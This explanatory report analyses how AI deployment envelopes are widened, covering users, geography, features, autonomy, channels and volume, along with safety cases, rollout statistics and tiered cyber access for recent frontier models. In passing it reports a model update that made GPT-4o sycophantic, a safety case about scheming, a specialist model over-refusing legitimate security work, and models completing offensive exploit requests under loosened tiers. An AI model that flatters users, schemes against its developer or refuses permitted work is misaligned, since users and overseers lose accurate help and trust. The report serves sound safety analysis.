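# Dimensions along which an AI deployment envelope can be widened

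## What a deployment envelope is and what it means to widen it

A deployment envelope is the set of conditions under which a developer allows an AI system to operate: who may use it, where, with which features, with how much freedom to act, through which routes and at what volume. Developers usually start with a narrow envelope, watch what happens, and then widen it. Each decision to widen the envelope is a step, and each dimension a developer can widen without changing the others is an axis.

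There are six axes. Take an assistant that an energy supplier builds to answer questions about household bills:

- User population: at first only the supplier's own staff use it, later every customer does.
- Geography: it starts in Ireland, then opens in Germany, with a new language and new consumer law.
- Feature set: it begins by answering typed questions, and later also reads photographs of meters and looks up tariffs on the web.
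- Autonomy and permissions: it first drafts refunds for a clerk to approve, and later pays refunds of up to €50 by itself (one move along a scale with many levels).
- Integration channels: customers first reach it in the supplier's app, later also through a price-comparison site that calls it over an API, an interface for other software.
- Traffic volume: it handles 2,000 conversations a week, then 200,000.

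Strictly, widening a deployment envelope means permitting everything the old envelope permitted and something more. Moving the assistant from Ireland to Germany and closing the Irish service would replace known conditions with unknown ones rather than add to them, so it would not count as widening. Some envelopes can't be ranked by width. If one lets staff use an assistant that pays refunds, and another lets the public use one that only answers questions, neither is wider, because each permits something the other doesn't.

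### From aircraft to cars to AI in general

The term "envelope" comes from aviation. An aircraft's flight envelope is the range of speeds, altitudes and loads within which it can fly safely, and flight-test crews widen it gradually, changing one factor at a time. The safe limit for one factor can depend on the others. A speed that is ample in level flight can stall the same aircraft in a steep turn, so a separate limit on each factor would not be enough to keep a pilot safe. Similarly, an AI assistant that has behaved well when talking to the public and when handling refunds, but has never done both together, may not behave well when it first handles refunds for the public.

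Automated driving uses the same idea under the name "operational design domain" (ODD). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016), a revision of the 2014 standard J3016, made this the preferred term for much of what the earlier version had called a driving mode. *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), a vocabulary entry from the British standards body BSI, repeats SAE's 2018 definition of an ODD as the operating conditions in which a driving system, or one feature of it, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include limits on weather, place and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

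J3016 defines an ODD for each feature rather than for the whole car. One vehicle may have one feature for heavy traffic on access-controlled freeways and another for a mapped city centre, each with its own level of automation. The description therefore lists how much the system does separately from where it does it. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy with a commercial interest in the matter, says an ODD states where and under what conditions a vehicle operates but leaves out how the operator runs the service, what remote staff do and how far the service will scale. Exponent would put those in a separate document, a concept of operations. A deployment envelope covers what the system does, where it does it and how the service is run, which is why the list above includes autonomy and volume as well as geography.

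Guidance from the University of York asks developers of automated vehicles to show that the vehicle operates safely within its defined conditions, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. For example, a highly automated car that is about to leave its ODD can pull over and park. Most assistants have no such mechanism, so a language model that nobody tested in Portuguese will generally still answer a question in Portuguese. Much of an assistant's boundary therefore lies outside the model, in account checks, regional blocks and permission settings.

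In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits, Khlaaf (2023) extended the ODD from cars to AI in general. She argued that nobody can assess the risk of a general-purpose model without a defined operating envelope, because the model has too many possible applications. She compared this to aircraft certification, where a regulator approves a particular design against particular requirements and has no procedure for certifying a "generic" vehicle. She proposed five categories for describing an AI system's ODD: the application, the users and other people involved, the "vector" (interfaces such as APIs, along with data and infrastructure), the protected characteristics of those affected, and the assets at stake. Assessors then go through the categories and look for hazards that arise when they interact. Khlaaf offers the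 list as a baseline for others to extend. It overlaps heavily with the six axes but has no category for traffic volume.

Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, treat deciding how finely to describe these conditions as one of the main difficulties. Their method, first issued in 2022, has developers write down a system's autonomous capabilities separately from its "operational domain model", their broader name for an ODD. A coarse model misses differences that matter. For example, "wall" is too vague for a robot whose laser sensor cannot detect a translucent one, and "people" is too vague for a shuttle bus that meets children. A very fine model produces too many combinations of elements to analyze. Hawkins and colleagues also accept that no one can specify every scenario in an open environment such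 as a city street.

Ryan and McDermid raise a deeper doubt in their 2024 position paper, *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* People describe a domain in human terms, such as rain, fog or road markings, but a machine-learning component processes arrays of numbers, and its failures need not follow the human categories. In their example, an image classifier labelled street art on a building as a bus. They argue that tightening the human description closes only a few more gaps and may create false confidence. They would rather probe the trained model to find the domain it can actually handle, though they are unsure how feasible that is. Their argument concerns perception in vehicles, but it seems to apply at least as strongly to assistants. "Adults in Ireland" is a legal and commercial category, and there is no particular reason for a model's behaviour to change at its boundary.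 The axes therefore describe what a developer permits but are not a reliable guide to where the system works.

### Why a safety case names its deployment context

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) adapts them to the most capable general-purpose models and divides a safety case into four parts: the objectives the system must meet, the arguments that it meets them, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds.

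The deployment envelope is part of a safety case's scope. The same model can be safe enough for forty trained clerks and not for the general public, so a claim that a model is safe is incomplete unless it specifies the context. Buhl and colleagues include in that context who can access the model and how. They want the scope to specify the system, its intended deployment, time limits, excluded uses, and which future changes the existing case covers and which require an updated one. Their example of a change in deployment context is expanding access. A developer could write a case that covers any number of adult customers in one country and lapses when the service opens in a second.

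In practice, deployment scope is often left vague. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend). The argument applied to "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell whether that meant particular teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. The safety case also left several axes unspecified, namely the class of task, autonomy level, tool access and scale. The reviewers were also unsure whether Google DeepMind had used the document for a deployment decision, so it may be unfair to hold it to that standard. They recommend that developers state explicit triggers for re-evaluation,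 including changes in deployment scope, model updates and jumps in capability.

Feakins and colleagues object that much of the work on safety cases for frontier AI concentrates on the single decision to deploy, whereas in older industries a safety case follows a system from early design to retirement. The criticism applies only partly to Buhl and colleagues, who call for updates after release. It matters for widening because a safety case that a developer writes for launch and never updates describes the narrowest envelope the system will ever have.

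### Sixty-four envelopes, of which a rollout visits a few

It helps to write an envelope as one setting per axis:

E = (users, geography, features, autonomy, channels, volume)

If each of the six axes has only two settings, narrow and wide, the energy supplier's assistant has 2⁶ = 64 possible envelopes. With three settings per axis, it has 729. Hawkins and colleagues warn about this explosion of combinations.

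No rollout goes through all 64 combinations. A developer who widens one axis at a time and never goes back passes through seven, the starting point plus one after each of six steps. A developer who makes three launches, each widening two axes, passes through four and never observes the other sixty. Nobody has a commercial reason to run most of those sixty, but some of them are the comparisons that would show which change caused a problem.

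### What widening does to expected harm

To compare steps on different axes, it's useful to have a single quantity that all of them affect:

expected harm per week = n × p × s × (1 − r)

n is the number of uses in a week, p is the chance that a use goes wrong, s is the average harm a failed use would cause without intervention, and r is the share of that harm that people or safeguards prevent or undo.

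Invented figures for the refund assistant show how it works. At 2,000 conversations a week, with 1 in 200 producing a wrong refund, the assistant makes 10 errors a week. If each would cost €40 and the approving clerk catches three quarters of the cost, the expected loss is 10 × €40 × 0.25, or €100 a week. If traffic rises to 200,000 conversations a week and nothing else changes, the loss becomes €10,000. If traffic stays at 2,000 but the clerk is removed, so that only customers' complaints recover money and r falls from 0.75 to 0.25, the loss is €300. With both changes, it is €30,000. Because the terms multiply, removing the clerk adds €200 a week at the lower traffic and €20,000 at the higher.

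The last term needs particular care because expected harm depends on how much harm gets through. Expected harm doubles when r falls from 0.99 to 0.98, but rises by only 2% when r falls from 0.50 to 0.49. A deployment that relies on a very good safeguard is therefore sensitive to small losses in that safeguard's effectiveness.

Safety engineers use similar expressions. Khlaaf scores each hazard by multiplying its probability by its severity. Barrett and colleagues borrow a scheme from car safety that rates severity, exposure and controllability, which correspond roughly to s, n and r, to decide how much rigour a system needs. That rigour is meant to lower p.

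| Axis | Terms a step moves most directly | Terms it may also move | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| User population | p, s | n, r | New users bring different requests and motives, and some are easier to hurt or less likely to notice an error |
| Geography | p, r | s, n | Tests and filters built for one language or legal system may fit another badly |
| Feature set | p, s | r | Each feature adds ways to fail and new things to damage |
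| Autonomy and permissions | r, s | p | Nobody checks each action, and a single action can do more |
| Integration channels | r, p | n, s | The developer sees less of each use and controls less of its setting |
| Traffic volume | n | r | Human reviewers may not keep pace |

These entries follow from the definition of each axis. Their sizes have to be determined from evidence and will differ between systems. Volume is the only axis that comes close to changing just one term.

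Increased use can also invalidate a safety case, even if nothing else changes. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues call a risk unacceptable if the system has a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. This limit applies to the whole deployment, so a system with a billion uses a year would need an average chance per use below one in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶), and ten times the traffic would require a chance ten times lower. No developer can verify such a figure by running test prompts. Barrett and colleagues note that, for conventional critical systems, no known method can demonstrate failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻⁹ through black-box testing alone.

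The expression is best treated as a way to keep track of its terms. It lumps different kinds of failure together, though a clerk who catches most wrong refunds may catch no wrong legal advice. A more careful version calculates p × s × (1 − r) for each kind of failure, adds up the results and multiplies by n. Even that gives only an expected value, so frequent small losses and a remote chance of disaster can come out equal. Khlaaf also regards estimating the probabilities for AI systems as an open problem. The formula is still useful for getting a developer to specify which term a step will change, and how.

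### A wider envelope is not a more capable model

A deployment envelope is what a developer lets an AI system do, for whom and how often, as distinct from the system's capability, which is what it can do. Either can change without the other. A developer can widen the envelope by opening last year's model to a million more people, or raise capability by putting a stronger model into a product whose users, features and permissions stay the same.

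A system can do great harm without great capability if its deployment envelope is wide enough. Barrett and colleagues cite two software failures that involved nothing like an intelligent adversary. In July 2024, a faulty configuration update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. In August 2012, an erroneous deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to market within 45 minutes, costing the firm over $460 million. On their reading, the harm came from access to a privileged pathway and the failure of ordinary controls. In the terms above, s was enormous and r was low.

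Putting a more capable model in an unchanged envelope mostly changes p, often for the better, since better models make fewer plain mistakes. It can also make the other terms worse. Clerks may find a fluent, well-argued error harder to spot, which lowers r, and a model that can complete harder tasks can do more damage with the same permissions.

Adding features makes it harder to distinguish a new model from a change of envelope. Web access lets a model do things it could not do before, though its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. Barrett and colleagues could not establish whether the "AI model" in Google DeepMind's case meant the language model alone or the model together with its tools, memory and guardrails. A workable convention is to count a change of weights as a new model, and a change in tools, memory or permissions as a change of envelope.

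Developers often release a new model and widen the envelope at the same time. A launch is a natural time to announce new features and open new markets, and better test scores can be used to argue for trusting the model with more. Changing the model as well adds a seventh factor to the six axes, so with two settings each, the number of combinations rises from 64 to 128. It also weakens the developer's record because, as Barrett and colleagues point out, safety evidence for one version doesn't guarantee that the next is safe. The p that a team measured over months in the narrow envelope may not hold for the new model.

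## More traffic with everything else unchanged

When only traffic grows, the energy supplier's assistant answers the same kind of question from the same kind of customer, under the same permissions, but 200,000 times a week instead of 2,000. In the expression for expected harm, n × p × s × (1 − r), n grows a hundredfold. The chance of failure per use, p, should stay the same, because a model's answer to one customer doesn't depend on how many others are asking. Harm and benefit then grow in proportion, so a service that was worth running at the lower volume is still worth running at the higher one.

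In practice, traffic seldom grows without other changes. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT for a broader range of tasks over time and that its users have become more global and diverse. Rijo (2026) reports in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* that practical advice now makes up the largest share of requests, at 28.1%. Since p is an average over tasks, it changes with the mix of tasks even if the model handles each one as well as before.

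Even if the mix of traffic stays the same, the argument from proportion is weaker when traffic grows a lot. The developer's estimate of p may be too imprecise for the new volume, human reviewers may not keep up, attackers may become interested, and a single fault can affect every customer at once.

### Rare failures begin to appear

If an event has not happened in n independent uses, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate is p, the chance of no events in n uses is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e⁻ⁿᵖ when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3, so if the rate were much above 3/n, the event would probably have happened at least once.

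Suppose a developer observes one million sessions without a failure. The failure rate could still be as high as 3 in a million, which at one billion sessions a week allows 3,000 failures a week. This is an upper bound, and the true number may be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a week, the developer would need three billion sessions without a failure, or three weeks at full traffic. Much of the evidence about very rare failures at a given volume can therefore come only from running at something like that volume.

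The rule also assumes that someone would have noticed every failure. If monitoring catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6,000 a week. A million sessions from 20,000 regular users also contain less information than one session from each of a million people, because one person's sessions tend to resemble each other.

At ChatGPT's scale, small rates become large counts. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. In *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, the Australian Psychological Society applied these rates to 800 million weekly users and got 1.2 million and 560,000 people. A pilot with 2,000 weekly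 users from the same population would include about three people in the first group and one or two in the second.

By September 2026, ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users. At the 2025 rates, that would mean 1.8 million and 840,000 people a week. These figures assume that only the number of users has changed, because OpenAI gave no new rates in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). OpenAI also warns that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can change the estimates substantially.

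These counts of people who may be in distress show how often a bad answer could be dangerous, especially for vulnerable users, but not that ChatGPT caused the distress or answered badly. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, newer models followed the company's safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. These tests don't measure the failure rate in live traffic, but to illustrate the scale, if one in a hundred of those 1.2 million people received a bad answer, that would be 12,000 people a week.

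### Human review does not grow with traffic

Suppose one in five conversations with the energy supplier's assistant ends in a refund, and one clerk can check 400 refunds a week. At 2,000 conversations a week, she can check them all, and as before she prevents three quarters of the loss from errors, leaving €100 a week. At 200,000 conversations a week, there are 40,000 refunds, and she can check 1% of them. If the supplier pays the rest unchecked, r falls from 0.75 to 0.0075. The 1,000 wrong refunds a week, at €40 each, then cost the supplier about €39,700 after her checks. A 100-fold increase in traffic has raised the weekly loss nearly 400-fold.

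If the supplier pays the refunds without checking them, the assistant gains autonomy, although nobody has formally decided to give it more. The supplier could instead make customers wait or hire 99 more clerks.

Review works better for measuring errors than for stopping them. A random sample of 500 conversations estimates the rate of a common error about as precisely in a service with 200,000 conversations as in one with 2,000, but reviewers can stop only the errors that fall in the sample.

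Automated filters can select cases for people to read, but when the cases are rare, most of the flags can be false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a hypothetical filter catches 99% of these messages and wrongly flags 1% of the others. In a million messages, it would catch 99 of the 100 real cases and raise 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. A stricter filter would reduce the reviewers' workload but miss more people. OpenAI describes the same trade-off and says it has to tolerate some false positives.

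International Business Times' *Inside Project Lily*, citing a 404 Media investigation, reports that OpenAI has hired hundreds of contractors to read anonymized excerpts of ChatGPT conversations. They rate answers to improve the model's style and judgement, which is different work from intervening when a user is in danger. Even a thousand reviewers, each reading 100 conversations a day, would get through only 500,000 in a five-day week. That is fewer than the 560,000 people in the psychosis and mania estimate, and false alarms would add to the conversations needing review.

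Staff numbers are only part of the problem. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI did not see the scale of disturbing conversations because its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material. More investigators with the same instructions might have missed those conversations too. The threshold for action also matters. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user*, citing The Wall Street Journal, says the company typically referred about 15 to 30 cases a year to law enforcement, while some investigators pushed for far more. OpenAI's legal team argued for users' privacy, so the low number reflects a policy choice as well as any limit on capacity.

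More traffic does not have to lower r. The developer of a larger service can usually pay for specialist staff and better filters, and hears about a common fault sooner because more people report it. But they have to fund the staff and filters before the traffic arrives.

### Popularity attracts attackers

Finding a way to trick an assistant takes effort, and the reward depends partly on how often the trick can be used. A phrase that gets a €50 refund out of the energy supplier's assistant may not be worth a week's work if staff would notice ten unusual refunds among 400. Staff could easily miss the same ten among 40,000, and a gang could try for hundreds.

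There is good evidence that organized groups misuse popular assistants. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes banning a cluster of accounts that promoted a supposed expert community based in Israel while hiding the operators' Russian origins. The campaign appears to have reached relatively small audiences. This case doesn't show that ChatGPT's popularity attracted the operators, since they may have just wanted a capable writing tool. Popularity plausibly attracts attacks for economic reasons, but this is less well supported than the arithmetic showing that more traffic produces more rare failures.

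The rule of three assumes that future sessions will resemble past ones. That assumption fails if attackers arrive, because an attacker searches for a request that makes the assistant fail and then repeats it. A million sessions with ordinary customers and no failures would be little help in predicting how often the assistant will fail in the first week that someone tries to break it.

### One fault reaches everyone at once

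A thousand conversations with one model share the same weights, instructions and filters, so a fault in any of these can affect every conversation at once, whereas a thousand clerks make different mistakes on different days.

Expected harm doesn't show whether failures are spread out or happen together. Suppose the refund assistant fails independently in 1 of every 200 conversations. At 200,000 conversations a week, it makes about 1,000 errors, and nearly every week falls between 900 and 1,100. Now suppose it works perfectly except for one week in 200, when a bad update makes every conversation fail. The long-run average is still 1,000 errors a week, but the supplier sees none for years and then 200,000 in a single week, far more than its support staff can handle.

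Clean sessions also provide much less evidence about this kind of failure, because the relevant sample size is the number of updates or weeks. Fifty clean weeks put an upper bound of about 3/50, or 6%, on the chance of a bad week, whether the assistant handled a thousand or a billion conversations in that time.

The faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed millions of Windows machines was a correlated failure of this kind. AI models can also fail together less visibly. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made the company's GPT-4o model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter its users. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes OpenAI's admission that it had no specific deployment evaluations tracking sycophancy. Nothing crashed, and a user who got an over-agreeable answer had no obvious reason to complain.

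### Starting with 1% of users

Software companies limit the damage from a bad update by releasing each update to a small random share of users first. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (Zhao, Liu and Deb, 2019) describes a system from Uber. In the paper's example, an engineer turns on a new feature for 1% of users, then for 5%, 20%, 50% and finally 100%, moving up one stage a day. Until the last stage, a control group of equal size keeps the old version. Software continuously compares the two groups and alerts the engineer if a key metric gets worse, so that the engineer can pause or reverse the release.

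An ordinary significance test that runs every hour will eventually raise a false alarm. Zhao and colleagues instead use a sequential test, which limits the rate of false alarms no matter how often it runs. They also correct for the similarity between sessions from the same user, which would otherwise make the data look more conclusive than they are.

A 1% stage is very good at catching a fault that affects everyone, and it exposes only 1% of users. It's much worse at catching rare failures. If a service has n sessions a week and a new version handles a share f of them for a week without a failure, the rule of three bounds the failure rate at 3/(fn), which allows up to 3/f failures a week at full traffic. That limit doesn't depend on n, so after a clean week at 1%, there could still be up to 300 failures a week at full release, whatever the size of the service.

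| Share of traffic | Clean conversations in a week, out of 200,000 | Upper bound on failure rate | Failures a week still possible at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000 | 0.15% | 300 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 0.03% | 60 |
| 20% | 40,000 | 0.0075% | 15 |
| 50% | 100,000 | 0.003% | 6 |

A 1% stage also creates little work for the support team and gives attackers little to gain, so it is weak evidence of how either will behave at full traffic.

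### How an algorithm chooses the next percentage

When the monitoring software raises no alert, the feature may be sound, or there may be too little data to tell. Zhao and colleagues therefore separate the decision to stop from the decision to expand, and compare three ways to make the second. A time-based schedule moves up after a fixed period without an alert. A power-based schedule picks a sample large enough to have a good chance of detecting a difference of a size chosen in advance. A risk-based schedule chooses the largest next stage that satisfies

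P(N × δ ≤ −C | data) ≤ R

N is the number of users who will have had the new feature by the end of the next stage, and δ is the average change in the outcome per user. C is the largest loss the company will tolerate, and R is the highest probability it will accept of losing that much or more. For example, the company might accept at most a 10% chance of losing trips from 1,000 users.

Suppose the feature's estimated effect on the share of users who take a trip is zero, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points. There is then a 10% chance that the feature lowers the share by at least 0.64 points, so the algorithm would allow about 156,000 users in total. If more data reduced the standard deviation to 0.1 points, the limit would rise to about 780,000.

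Zhao and colleagues tested the schedules on data from a real feature release, to which they added an artificial change averaging 5%. The risk-based schedule detected the change after 44 hours on average, compared with 52 to 58 for the others. It exceeded the tolerated loss in 12% of runs, close to the 10% target. The metric was a common event, with a mean of 0.7, and the schedules needed roughly 9,000 to 11,000 observations on average to detect the change. A harm that occurs once in a million uses would probably not appear in a sample of that size.

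*Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) describes an algorithm that uses one loss budget for the whole release. The company chooses a "risk of ruin", the highest probability of exhausting that budget that it will accept, and the algorithm divides this risk among the stages. With ten stages and an overall risk of 5%, an equal division gives each stage about 0.51%. Before each stage, the algorithm estimates the remaining budget and finds the largest group, up to half the users, that keeps the chance of exhausting that budget within the stage's allowance. If no group is small enough, nobody gets the new version.

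In most of Li and colleagues' simulations, the release exhausted its budget about 1.2% of the time, below the 5% allowed. The algorithm failed to control this risk when the new version's effect kept worsening from stage to stage, because it predicts the next stage from earlier ones. This is a serious limitation for AI systems, since overloaded reviewers and newly arrived attackers would cause this kind of decline. Li and colleagues also assume that one user's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, which would be false if users of both versions waited for the same support team.

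Both algorithms need a metric that the company can measure promptly and average across users, such as crashes, orders or completed trips. This works poorly for rare, severe harm, because many small gains can offset a few disasters in the average. A model that flatters users might even raise satisfaction scores while doing harm.

OpenAI says it doesn't rely on live traffic alone to study sensitive conversations because they are rare. It also tests models before release on difficult cases chosen because they are likely to produce bad answers. Such tests can expose a failure that might never appear in a 1% stage, but they can't show how often it will happen in ordinary use, and someone has to think of the failure first. Limited review capacity is simpler to manage. The developer can cap weekly traffic at what its staff can handle and raise the cap only after adding reviewers.

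## Opening access to a wider user population

When access opens from a vetted group to the public, a product can fail more often and do more harm even if its features stay the same. The developer picked the vetted users for being more trustworthy or more skilled than the public, so their experience isn't a fair guide to everyone else's. A staged rollout doesn't have this problem, because its first 1% of users are a random sample.

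The overall failure rate, p, is an average over groups of users:

p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …

Each w is a group's share of the uses, and each numbered p is that group's failure rate. Suppose the energy supplier's own staff are the first to use its refund assistant. As before, one conversation in 200 ends in a wrong refund costing €40, and staff prevent three quarters of the loss, so the expected harm is 5 cents per conversation.

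When customers start using the assistant, nine tenths of their conversations are just as routine, but one tenth concern disputed debts or half-remembered tariffs, where the assistant fails 1 time in 20. That raises p from 0.5% to 0.95%. If the average error now costs €60, because the disputed bills are larger, and customers notice only enough errors to prevent half the loss, expected harm is 28.5 cents per conversation, nearly six times as much as before, even though the software and the amount of traffic are the same.

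These customers are all honest, but some members of the public will try to make the assistant fail. For them, p depends on how well the assistant resists these attempts.

### A vetted group rarely contains an attacker

If 1 in 10,000 members of the public would try to misuse a model, and vetting keeps out 99% of them, then about one in a million vetted users is malicious. A pilot with 1,000 vetted users would have a 99.9% chance of containing no malicious users, while an unvetted public service with a million users would have about 100.

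A pilot without misuse is therefore almost no evidence about whether the safeguards prevent misuse. Such a result would be certain if the safeguards stopped every attack, but it would still occur 99.9% of the time if they stopped none. A manager who began with even odds between those two possibilities should still have nearly even odds afterward. Running the pilot for longer helps very little, since the same honest people keep using the model.

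Vetting doesn't remove every threat. Someone may steal an approved account, an employee may turn against their employer, and a model may take harmful actions that nobody asked for. Developers can also learn a lot from pilots about how useful a model is and where its refusals get in the way of honest work. For example, security researchers told OpenAI that its specialist model GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing legitimate requests, and OpenAI trained the next version to refuse less.

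### How tiered access works

Tiered access means giving different users different safeguards on the same service. Toh and Jain (2026) propose in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* that access should become narrower and more conditional as a system's capability, autonomy and potential for harm increase. They haven't tested their scheme, but developers already run similar programs.

Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity program, has two tiers above standard access. Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, such as reviewing code and analyzing malicious software. Daybreak Red is for organizations whose authorized work includes attacking systems to find their weaknesses.

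According to OpenAI's help page, an individual who wants Blue access needs a paid plan, a physical security key and a verified identity. The key makes it much harder for a thief to take over an approved account, and OpenAI switches off password and text-message sign-in for these users. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval, because OpenAI also considers the intended use and whether the applicant can strengthen security more widely.

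Approval then covers only particular purposes. Users may work only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell the access or build it into a product for their own customers. These limits rely heavily on users' promises, because a request to break into a server can look the same whether or not the server's owner has agreed to it.

Approved users can enable a looser refusal boundary, which is the line between requests the model will help with and requests it turns down. Until they do, they get the same refusals as everyone else, so one person may move between two envelopes. The boundary can also be tightened for some users. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its model GPT-6 Astra describes training the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

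OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows how much the tiers can differ. OpenAI tested how often its models would complete advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several flaws into one attack.

| Model and access | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
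| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue access removed the separate filters that screen cybersecurity requests, but the model itself still refused nearly everything in this test. The jump to 95% came with a specially trained model, so it reflects a change of model as well as a change of envelope. The test also covers only advanced requests, and Blue may make much more difference to the everyday defensive work it is meant for.

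Logging lets the developer check what users do with this freedom. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a default requirement to keep data from the company's Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. Some customers in its cybersecurity program are exempt for now because they already had agreements under which Anthropic stores nothing.

The last step is revoking access. A developer that hosts its own model can do this for any account, as Toh and Jain point out, but not once people have downloaded the model. OpenAI gave its existing individual users until 1 October 2026 to meet the new security requirements or lose their Daybreak access. Revoking access prevents further use, but an attacker keeps any working attack code the model has written.

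In the expression for expected harm, identity checks lower p by keeping attackers out, while logging and revocation raise r. The tier's looser boundary raises p and s for any malicious user who gets through, so the tier's safety is limited by how well it checks who enters.

### Claude Mythos Preview: from fifty organizations to two hundred

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to a restricted set of partners (Willison, 2026). The model was general-purpose, but Anthropic considered it so good at finding security flaws that the software industry needed time to prepare.

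Anthropic's partner program page, *Project Glasswing*, lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The partners were to use the model for defensive work, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits.

By June, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic then added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first. The 10,000 flaws are good evidence that the model is useful to defenders, but no evidence of how it would respond to criminals.

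Anthropic wrote on 2 June that general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built. To reach the public, it offered one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5, which was in use by 12 June, has safeguards that block or limit its performance in risky areas, while Claude Mythos 5 lifts some of them for vetted organizations. Both went offline that month after a US government order about access by foreign nationals, and later returned.

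The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also share one underlying model. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic measured 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. The public version therefore seems to lose very little for most scientific work. The loss is presumably much larger in cybersecurity, where the safeguards are meant to intervene.

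### GPT-5.6: a launch limited at the government's request

In late June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request. Reuters reported, in an article carried by TechCentral, that access went first to a small group of vetted partners and that OpenAI shared their details with the authorities. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an order that let developers voluntarily offer powerful models to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners.

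It is unclear how much say officials had over individual customers. The headline *OpenAI Will Initially Only Release ChatGPT 5.6 To Government-Approved Customers* (Washenko, 2026) implies that they approved each one. The Reuters account establishes only that the government knew who the customers were, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, complained about the government choosing customers.

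OpenAI called the arrangement a short-term step and expected broader availability within weeks. By August it was running GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the family, in production with filters on cybersecurity requests.

### GPT-6 Astra: one model with two envelopes

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Critical is a threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for matching safeguards to dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, concluded that Astra had crossed it. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

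Choosing who gets access matters more when a model can carry out every step of an attack. With a weaker model, an attacker needs the skill to fill in the missing steps, and few people have it. With the more capable model, anyone who gets past the safeguards is a potential attacker, so opening access to the public adds more dangerous users than it would with a weaker one.

OpenAI therefore widened access to the model and access to its cyber skills separately. The general release began on 3 September. It went first to Daybreak customers and a select group, with paying ChatGPT users and wider business access to follow, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). For advanced cybersecurity work, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of alpha testers and then extend access to Daybreak Blue. At launch, the ordinary version helped with defensive tasks such as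 reviewing code for flaws but refused to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra reflect Daybreak Blue access, "not the default production configuration", according to a note published with them. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

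The default version should mostly have refused a paying subscriber who asked for the same attacks. The looser setting is the right one for judging how dangerous the model could be if its safeguards failed, but the score doesn't describe what the public can do with Astra. The public version's refusals are also not evidence that the Daybreak version is safe, so a safety case would have to treat the two versions as separate deployments.

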